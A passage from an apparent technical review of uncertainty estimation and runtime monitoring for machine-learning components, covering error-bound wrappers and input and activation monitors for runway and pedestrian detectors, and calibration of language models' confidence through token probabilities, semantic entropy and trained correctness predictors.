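| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves resolution but makes the estimates overconfident and far less reliable. But the last two columns may be misleading. A value near zero for variance minus resolution means that the network was right on almost all or wrong on almost all of the images that shared an estimate. This happens automatically if nearly every image has its own estimate, because the error rate for a single image is either 0 or 100%. Smooth methods produce many distinct estimates, so most of their Brier score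 would then appear as unreliability even if they were well calibrated.

The total Brier score does not have this problem. By that measure the forest is slightly better than the ordinary tree, and the fuzzy and soft trees are worse. Smoothing also weakens the guarantee, because an ordinary leaf's bound comes from counting errors in that leaf, while a weighted average of several bounds does not correspond to any group of images whose errors were counted.

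### Missing factors and changing conditions

A wrapper can separate cases only by factors that its designers thought of and the system can measure. In the pedestrian study, these factors included the pedestrian's distance and how much of the person was hidden. The simulator supplied these values for every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. If a real car's detector missed a pedestrian, the car would need another sensor to detect the person before it could measure the distance.

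If the wrapper leaves out a factor that causes errors, a leaf's bound still holds as long as conditions stay the same, because those errors were already counted. The bound fails if they become common enough to push the error rate above it. In the earlier example, the leaf for little rain and daylight had an error rate of 0.10% and a bound of 0.30%. If vandals put stickers on 1% of the signs and the network misreads half of those, the error rate rises to about 0.6%, but the wrapper still outputs 0.30%.

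A broader scope check may catch some changes of this kind. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* builds on a check that measures the statistical distance between current data and the development data. The check has been tried on traffic signs and people. It can respond to a change that nobody listed as a factor, if the change appears in the data being compared.

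Another remedy is to keep counting errors after deployment. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and update an estimate for each one from field data. The component can run in "shadow mode" while the data come in, so that its outputs do not affect the vehicle. For a situation with r successes and f failures, and no prior preference between the two, the expected failure rate and the remaining uncertainty about it are

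(f + 1) / (r + f + 2) and 2 / (r + f + 2)

Eight successes without a failure give an expected failure rate of 10% and an uncertainty of 0.2. If the system cannot tell which of several situations it is in, it divides the evidence between them by probability. With a 70% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.7 failures in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles on road images. It revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate hid.

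The expected rate is much less cautious than a wrapper's bound. After eight successes, the expected rate is 10%, while the Clopper-Pearson bound at 99.9% confidence is still 58%. The situations also form a fixed grid instead of a tree fitted to the errors, so their number grows quickly. Three factors with two values each make eight situations, and ten such factors make 1,024, many of which a test fleet would rarely encounter.

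*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) adds the neural network's own uncertainty to such external conditions. It feeds the spread of outputs across Monte Carlo dropout passes, the completeness of the training data, and the operating conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Unlike a leaf's error bound, the resulting confidence depends on how the engineers set the links between these factors.

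Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project that applied an uncertainty wrapper to an existing component at IAV, an automotive engineering company. The institute's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification on describing and measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

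## Monitors that check inputs and internal activations

Error predictors and uncertainty wrappers learn from a record of the component's mistakes, but other external estimators don't need one. For these, engineers describe normal operation, and a monitor rejects an output when the vehicle's position, the camera image or the network's activations depart from that description. Most of these monitors give a yes or no instead of a probability, and some can reject an image before the component has processed it.

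### Conditions, training data and correctness

Consider an aircraft whose camera feeds a network that draws a box around the runway. Engineers can ask three things about each picture:

- Is the aircraft in the conditions that they designed the network for, such as a normal approach in clear daylight? These conditions form the *operational design domain*.
- Does the picture resemble the training pictures? If not, it is *out of distribution*.
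- Will this network be right on this picture? The inputs on which it is right form its *model scope*.

An input's similarity to the training data does not determine whether the network's output is correct. An aircraft on a perfect approach may film a snow-covered runway when no training picture had snow. The network may still find that runway, and then miss an ordinary one that looks just like its training pictures. A supervisor needs to know whether the output is correct, but nobody can compute that in flight without knowing where the runway is, so many monitors test whether the input is familiar instead.

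Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that an input's familiarity is a poor substitute for whether the network is right about it, partly because familiarity has no clear boundary. They tested a network on photographs that they brightened in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step marks the point where a photograph becomes unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every photograph brightened by one step would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

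They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of which images they had added to the test. Across 54 combinations of network and image set, it still let errors through, because networks also fail on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new categories, so that every answer on them was wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in the median test. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker.

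The 7% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because the figure depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new category. A perfect detector of new images would catch 94% of the errors if half of the images were new, but 14% if 1% were new.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on detecting the network's errors instead of unfamiliar images. They recommend scoring on errors, which takes no extra data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods don't measure unfamiliarity. Some measure the network's uncertainty, which is also high for familiar but ambiguous images, and others measure distance between activations, which doesn't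 necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar.

### Rules on position and attitude

The operational design domain is the easiest of the three to monitor, because engineers can write much of it down as limits on sensor values. For the runway task, Dario and colleagues use six:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
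| Sideways angle from the approach path | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Satellite positioning and motion sensors would supply the values, and the monitor rejects the image if any value is out of range. Engineers can verify and certify such rules by conventional methods. But the rules cover only part of the domain, which also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway. The monitor could not check those conditions because the image collection had no weather data.

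Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested similar limits on a drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land on people, and a detector looked for mannequins on the ground. The limits were a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera tilt of up to 10°. Over all flights, 74% of the detections were real mannequins, and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. On images within the limits, 96% of the detections were real, and the detector found 87% of the mannequins.

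The improvement is large partly because the flights were far outside the limits. Some went up to 80 m or down to 10 m, and two had the camera tilted by 45°. The figures also don't show how many correct detections the limits would discard.

### Image statistics, autoencoders and SafeML

To check whether a picture resembles the training pictures, Torens and colleagues reduce it to four numbers between 0 and 1:

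- *Brightness* is the average grey value.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of colour, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy* is −(1/8) Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels with grey value i out of 256. It is low when contrast is low.
- *Edges* is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.

Dario and colleagues compute the same four numbers for every training image, fit a curve to each number's distribution, and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls in a cut-off region.

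A check of this kind can detect only what its numbers measure. When Torens and colleagues blurred the picture by sticking three layers of clear tape over the lens, brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01. On flights within the limits, it never fell below 0.1. None of the four numbers describes what is in the picture, so a city street with ordinary light and contrast could pass as a runway. Keser et al., in *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD*, study the encodings that large pretrained image networks produce, which give a richer description of the picture. Using these encodings requires neither changes to the component nor examples of unfamiliar images.

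An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on the component's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. The monitor rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold.

*SelfOracle*, an autoencoder that monitors images from the front camera of a simulated car, could warn of driving errors about six seconds ahead, according to *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The paper notes that its test tracks introduced disturbances gradually, which made early warnings easier. The main criticism of SelfOracle, made in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it has no information about how the driving network works.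 SelfOracle and the driving network have only their training images in common.

A monitor that checks only the input can reject images that the network classifies correctly. In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, Kühne, März and Gühmann set an autoencoder's threshold so that it accepted about 85% of clean handwritten digits. When they added strong noise, the autoencoder accepted none of the images, although the classifier still labeled 91% of them correctly.

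Their alternative runs the classifier on both the original image and the rebuilt one, and rejects the image if the two answers differ. On the same noisy digits, it accepted 77% of the images, and about 1.4% of the accepted answers were wrong. The comparison works because it tests whether the disturbance affects this classifier's answer, but it fails when both answers are wrong in the same way. On recordings of pen strokes with one channel played backwards, it accepted 60% of the samples, and 73% of those answers were wrong.

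*SafeML* compares groups of inputs instead of single ones. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

D = max_v |F_train(v) − F_recent(v)|

where F(v) is the share of images whose value for some feature is at most v. If 10% of the training images have a brightness of at most 0.3, but 70% of the last 50 frames do, the distance is at least 0.6. *Keep your Distance* (2022) cites evidence that accuracy falls as such distances grow, and adds a statistical test for whether a distance could be due to chance. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024), corrupted images of traffic signs and people were further from the training data than clean ones on every distance measure tried.

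Fraunhofer IESE later converted the distance into an expected error rate by fitting a curve to 1,500 batches of 50 traffic signs with increasing corruption. The curve gave an estimated error rate of 0 to 11% for ten ordinary batches and 88 to 100% for batches of house numbers, which a sign classifier cannot get right. A similar curve for a person detector gave 43 to 47% for street scenes from another collection. The detector may well find people in these scenes, but the demonstration includes no measured error rate to check the estimate against.

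SafeML can detect a fogged lens or a change of season, but a supervisor cannot use it to decide which of the 50 outputs to reject. This version takes its features from one of the component's last layers, so it depends on more than the input.

### Box monitors

Dario and colleagues define a model-scope monitor as any monitor that reads the component's activations or outputs, which includes softmax scores and ensembles. They use a *box monitor*, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced for classifiers in *Outside the Box*. To build one, engineers run the trained network on its training images and record, for each category, the lowest and highest activation of each neuron in a layer near the output. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer only if every neuron in that layer is within its range for the predicted category.

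In their small example with two neurons, four training inputs of one category produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The neurons' ranges, 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51, form a rectangle, or a box when there are more neurons. When the network assigns a new input to this category, the monitor checks whether its activations fall inside the rectangle. It rejects (0.45, 0.30) because the second value is too low. It accepts (0.31, 0.51), although no training input combined a low first value with a high second one.

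An activation outside the box shows that the network is responding in a way it never did in training. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an activation inside the box proves little, since the box can include empty space where no training activations fell. They reduce this space by sorting each category's activations into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. The check is fast because it takes two comparisons per neuron for each box.

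One odd training image can widen the ranges, and a harmless new image may fall just outside the range of one neuron among hundreds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version that tolerates a set number of neurons out of range. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong, since their activations should not count as normal. One of their networks got only 127 of 50,000 wrong. Across their 54 tests, leaving out such images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

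### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues (2026) tested the position rules, the image check and a box monitor on the same component, using computer-generated pictures of landing approaches. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures met the position limits, so they dropped the rest and trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways. For each runway the detector found, the box monitor compared the activations just before the output with ranges based only on correct detections.

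The test set had 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, with one runway in each. A picture counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew an extra box, or placed its box badly (an overlap of less than 70% of the combined area). By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The last three columns follow from the published figures:

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted |
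|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image check | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Position and box | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

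Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. But they rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting 41% at random would have lowered the hazard to 0.120. For a pilot relying on the accepted outputs, 17.7% would still be wrong, only slightly less than the 20.2% without the monitors.

Only the box monitor rejected wrong outputs clearly more often than right ones. For the position rules and the image check, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Adding the image check to the other two monitors lowered the residual hazard further but did not make the accepted outputs more reliable.

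Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 0.097 is close to the sum of their separate gains. This shows that the monitors reject mostly different pictures. It is not evidence that each one specialises in its own kind of error, because three monitors that rejected wrong outputs at the same rates but independently would gain about 0.102.

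The box monitor also has no activations to check when the detector draws no box. The detector's reported precision of 86.9% and recall of 78.1% imply about 480 missed runways but only about 260 false or badly placed boxes, so at least 220 pictures had no box. These pictures account for about half of the errors. (The published figures don't quite agree, since a recall of 78.1% would by itself make 21.9% of the pictures wrong.) Every test picture contains a runway, so rejecting any picture without a box would have caught all of these errors without reducing availability.

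### Noise, blur and fog

For a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same pictures in five ways at three strengths. They left out the position rules, which cannot respond to a change in the picture. The table shows the mildest and strongest levels, with the rejection rates again calculated from the published figures:

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Image check: wrong, right outputs rejected | Box monitor: wrong, right outputs rejected |
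|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85%, 80% | 23%, 12% |
| Brightness, strong | 61% | 100%, 100% | 34%, 25% |
| Out-of-focus blur, mild | 25% | 30%, 35% | 22%, 11% |
| Out-of-focus blur, strong | 62% | 100%, 100% | 21%, 40% |
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37%, 41% | 21%, 10% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 96%, 94% | 27%, 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur, mild | 27% | 19%, 20% | 18%, 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur, strong | 41% | 70%, 73% | 20%, 18% |
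| Noise, mild | 32% | 100%, nearly 100% | 12%, 17% |
| Noise, strong | 82% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 46% |

The image check left a residual hazard of zero under noise at every level, strong brightness, and the two stronger levels of out-of-focus blur. Under noise, it did so by rejecting every picture at the medium and strong levels and all but about 0.2% at the mild level. Rejecting everything is sensible under strong noise, where the detector is wrong on 82% of the pictures. But the detector is still right on 68% under mild noise, and the system loses nearly all of those correct outputs.

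In every row, the image check rejected right and wrong outputs at similar rates. It can detect that the pictures have changed, but not which outputs are wrong as a result. Strong fog made the detector moderately worse, yet the check rejected about 95% of the pictures. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 39%, but the check rejected 19% of the pictures, the same share as without corruption. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare. This argument is more convincing for a faulty camera than for fog, and rejecting so many pictures requires a fallback that can take over the landing.

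The box monitor caught at most about a third of the errors under any corruption. Under noise, it rejected correct outputs more often than wrong ones, so rejecting outputs at random would have worked better. The blind spot may explain this, because when noise hides the runway, the detector draws no box and the monitor has nothing to reject. If the detector still finds the runway, the activations may fall outside their usual ranges, which would lead the monitor to reject a correct box.

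The box monitor was the only monitor with information about how the detector had processed each picture. This information helped on clean pictures but hurt on noisy ones, because noise distorts it along with the detector's output. The image check worked without this information, so the detector's failures did not affect it, but it also could not identify pictures the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues recommend running the image check first, to remove plainly abnormal pictures, and the box monitor on the rest.

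### How far the result carries over

The experiment used only one small detector, one kind of object and computer-generated images. Each monitor had a single setting, so the table doesn't show whether a looser image check would have kept more of the correct outputs in fog. The study also did not test the detector's own confidence score as a monitor, beyond the fixed cut-off of 0.695 applied to every detection, so it cannot settle whether external monitors beat an in-component estimate.

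The poor results for the box monitor may also depend on the layer it used. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors detectors that use laser scans, reports earlier findings that the first layers of such networks reveal more about errors than the last, because they keep more spatial detail. It is unknown whether this holds for camera images of runways.

To catch missed objects, a monitor must work even when the detector reports nothing. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict, from the whole image and the detector's output, whether the detector has missed a person. This monitor again learns from recorded errors, so it needs labelled failures.

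Dario and colleagues judge the availability of their monitored system too low for safety-critical use. The weak separation on clean pictures matters more than the exact figures, because adding more monitors of the same quality would mostly reject more pictures without making the accepted outputs much more reliable.

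## Language models judging their own answers and each other's

Engineers can measure how far a runway detector's box is from the true one. A language model's answer is harder to score, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and a single wrong word can make a long answer incorrect. The uncertainty estimate can still come from either the model that wrote the answer or another model that reads it, and several recent studies compare the two directly.

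### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step, a softmax layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer with tokens w_1, …, w_T is the product

P(answer | question) = Π_t p(w_t | question, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so its probability works like the softmax score of an image classifier. For longer text, the product of the token probabilities mostly reflects length. An answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 99% each has a total probability of 13%, whether it is right or wrong. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities reduces the effect of length, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that it does not remove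 the effect entirely.

The product also splits the probability of one answer among its wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" each get only part of it, although a user would accept either.

How well token probabilities match real accuracy depends on how the developers trained the model. They first train it to predict text, which gives a *base* model, and then tune it to follow instructions in a chat. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The calibration error, computed over all four options, averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned ones, and 0.22 when the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. The tuned models, which are the ones people use, still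 answered more accurately than the base models.

### Asking the model about its answer

One can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true" or "yes". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this estimate, called *P(True)*, in 2022. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath's group found that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts, and could assess the validity of their own claims.

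P(True) gives one probability for an answer of any length, but it requires token probabilities, which many companies no longer provide. Users of those companies' models can instead ask the model for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "somewhat high", and use the reply as the estimate.

A model's confidence rating depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model for a confidence rating. The six models rated an answer higher when it appeared as their own, on average by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when they gave a percentage and 27 when they gave a phrase. The difference in the percentages they gave was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but 35 points for Qwen3 with 30 billion.

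Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, which improved calibration in nearly all of their tests. But they had the model rate all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. With so many wrong options, lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings improves calibration, so the result does not show that the new ratings better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

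### Agreement among sampled answers

Because the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can sample, say, ten answers and measure how much they agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures agreement in meaning and ignores wording. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is calculated over the groups:

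H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

In the simplest version, p_c is the share of samples in group c. Suppose ten samples for each of two questions look like this:

| Samples | Capital of France | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Paris" | "Canberra" |
| 2 | "It's Paris" | "It's Canberra" |
| 2 | "The capital is Paris" | "Sydney" |
| 1 | "Paris, France" | "The capital is Canberra" |
| 1 | "That would be Paris" | "It's Sydney" |
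| Entropy over wordings | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.61 |

The answers to each question have five different wordings, with the same frequencies for both questions, so the entropy over wordings is the same for both. The semantic entropy is zero for France, where all ten answers mean the same thing. For Australia, seven answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, so the semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61.

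If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would also be zero. A high value is ambiguous too, since samples vary both when the model does not know the answer and when the question is unclear. Lin and colleagues point out that these cases need different responses, looking up the missing fact in the first and asking the user what they meant in the second. An ensemble might help to separate them, but a deployed language model is usually a single set of weights, so it has no members to compare for disagreement.

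Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, tested semantic entropy while developing a rival method. With ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of short trivia questions. On 700 hard questions, many of which need long reasoning, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and using 40 samples per question did not improve it. The researchers give two reasons: the model often follows the same wrong line of reasoning in every sample, and the grouping model, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, cannot tell whether two answers of several paragraphs agree.

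Llama answered only 21% of the hard questions correctly, and only 3 out of 100 in one of the test's seven sets, so results for single sets mean little. But semantic entropy also scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method seems to work for short factual answers and fail for long reasoning, at least with this way of grouping answers.

### Stated confidence of frontier models in 2026

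ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a percentage with each answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

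The study compares these scores with 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Five models did worse than that. For an accurate model, a constant estimate equal to its overall accuracy is a stricter comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so a constant estimate would score 0.143, and its actual estimates scored 28% better. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105, about 50% better than the 0.208 from a constant estimate of 70.5%. The volunteer separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than the score of 0.105 alone suggests, although one person is weak evidence for comparing models with people.

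The two best models in that study do badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, calculates a root-mean-square calibration error from each model's stated confidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's figures for February 2026 were 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 34% of the questions correctly, and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 46% correctly. Mistakes in the exam may account for some of this error. An outside group estimated that around 30% of the reference answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question counts as overconfident. Even so, good calibration on one set of questions clearly does not carry over to a much harder one.

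*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar problem with mathematical proofs. None of the models it tested was well calibrated, and the lowest average errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. For a supervisor that accepts only the most confident answers, the error at the top confidence level matters more. That error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

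Results for newer models come from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. In one test, the models read values off pictures of charts and sometimes calculated with them:

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
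| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but this seems to be because its confidence is nearly fixed and happened to match its accuracy on an easy test. In a second test, where the models had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents, it again gave a confidence of about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents, where it was right 89% of the time, so its average confidence also seems to have changed little between the tests.

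The document test had only 41 tasks, and each model did every task three times. Sánchez also audited the automatic grader and found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how it marked answers.

### Training a model to predict its own success

A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still have information about its own errors in its weights or activations. The important question for choosing an estimator is whether the model has any such information that an external estimator could not learn.

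A fair comparison between a component's own confidence and an external model's estimate has to give both the same training. If engineers train only the external model on thousands of graded answers, using the general recipe for error predictors, and it beats the component's stated confidence, the training may explain the whole difference.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison with two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They recorded which MMLU questions each model answered correctly, fine-tuned copies of both models on about 10,000 of these records to output "yes" or "no", and tested the copies on about 3,500 other questions. A fine-tuned copy is strictly an external estimator because the original model stays unchanged, but it starts from the same weights and so has access to the information stored in them.

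In the most informative version, the predictor received only the question and had to predict whether the target model would get it right. In the other version, it also received the target's answer:

| Target | Predictor | Question only: accuracy, AUROC | With the answer: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6%, 0.747 | 80.7%, 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2%, 0.753 | 84.4%, 0.875 |
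| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1%, 0.763 | 84.6%, 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8%, 0.732 | 84.4%, 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. A predictor that always output "yes" would be about as accurate, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. The AUROC values show that both predictors learned to distinguish Llama's correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance, and that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

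Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models, but its lead was 0.031 when predicting Qwen and only 0.006 when predicting Llama. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, we would expect the two leads to be similar. Averaged over the two targets, each model predicted itself about 0.01 better than the other model did, which could be chance or a very small real advantage.

When the predictors also received the answer, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A predictor that can produce the right answer can compare it with the one it is given, so a stronger external model is more useful for this purpose than the model that gave the answer.

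Models without such training gave the same result. Xiao and colleagues had five small models judge one another's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Mistral-7B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.63, while Qwen3-8B judged them with an AUROC of 0.84.

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If a model has little special insight into its own errors, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, with the name of the answering model in the prompt. They compared this *generalized correctness model* with eight other copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on one model's record.

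The generalized model did better than the single-model predictors for all eight targets. Its average accuracy was 82.9% against 80.7%, and its average AUROC was 0.866 against 0.825. It was trained on eight times as many records as each single-model predictor, but records from other models are useful only if models tend to fail on similar questions. The generalized model was still better when one of the single-model predictors was trained until its results stopped improving.

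For answers from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the generalized model's AUROC was 0.781 given only the question, 0.852 given the chosen letter as well, and 0.890 given the full text of the answer. The last increase probably reflects the answer's wording as well as flaws in its written reasoning.

The predictor also worked for models whose records it had never seen. For Phi-3-mini it did better than a predictor trained on that model's own record (0.876 against 0.853), and for the stronger Qwen3-32B the two did equally well. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the predictor trained on MMLU still ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

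In the study, Llama3-70B's untrained P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584 on Llama's own answers, while the generalized model reached 0.849 with roughly a ninth of the parameters. But Llama reached 0.788 after training on its own record, as the table above shows. Training Llama therefore closes about three quarters of the gap, and only the remaining quarter can come from using a separate model trained on eight models' records.

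The practical difference for a supervisor is still large. With the threshold set so that 5% of accepted answers were wrong, a supervisor using the generalized model could accept 30 percentage points more of Llama's answers than one using P(True), and about 11 points more than one using a Qwen3-8B predictor trained only on Llama's record.

### The questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests on ordinary question sets can hide information a model has about itself. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If each model had a perfect private signal of whether it would succeed, one model could use its own signal to predict the other's success on factual questions with about 80% accuracy, without access to the other's signal.

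Ashuach and colleagues tested this with probes, mainly on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model read a question, and a probe on its activations learned to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. The target was either the same model or one of the others. They trained the probes on all questions, then tested them separately on the questions where the two models' results differed.

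On the full test sets, probes on the target model's own activations had no consistent advantage over outside probes, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues. On the questions where the models disagreed, probes on the target's own activations did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets. In mathematics, they had no advantage even on the questions where the models disagreed, and on one set of school-level problems the outside probes were usually better.

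The reported advantage of about 5% means that the better probe closes about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. When the test included the larger Qwen3-32B as an additional outsider, the three smaller models' own probes gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply that the AUROC rose from about 0.50 to 0.53, so the self-probe was only slightly better than guessing on these questions.

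The choice of test questions may also exaggerate the difference. Where the two models disagree, the outside model's signal about its own success points in the wrong direction for the target. This can lower the outside probe's score even if the target's own probe has learned nothing extra. The objection bears more on the size of the effect than on its existence, because the outside model's signal can be wrong in this way only if it reflects something particular to that model. The mathematics results also show that selecting these questions does not automatically favour self-probes.

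The advantage was absent in early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew with depth. This pattern would fit a model retrieving a particular fact or failing to. Models learn different facts from their training data, so one model's success at recalling a birthplace is weak evidence that another will recall it. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, by contrast, lies mostly in the problem itself, so any model can detect it.

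When Ashuach and colleagues removed everything from the factual questions except names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. Much of the probes' ability to predict a model's success therefore came from the question's topic, which is not private to the model.

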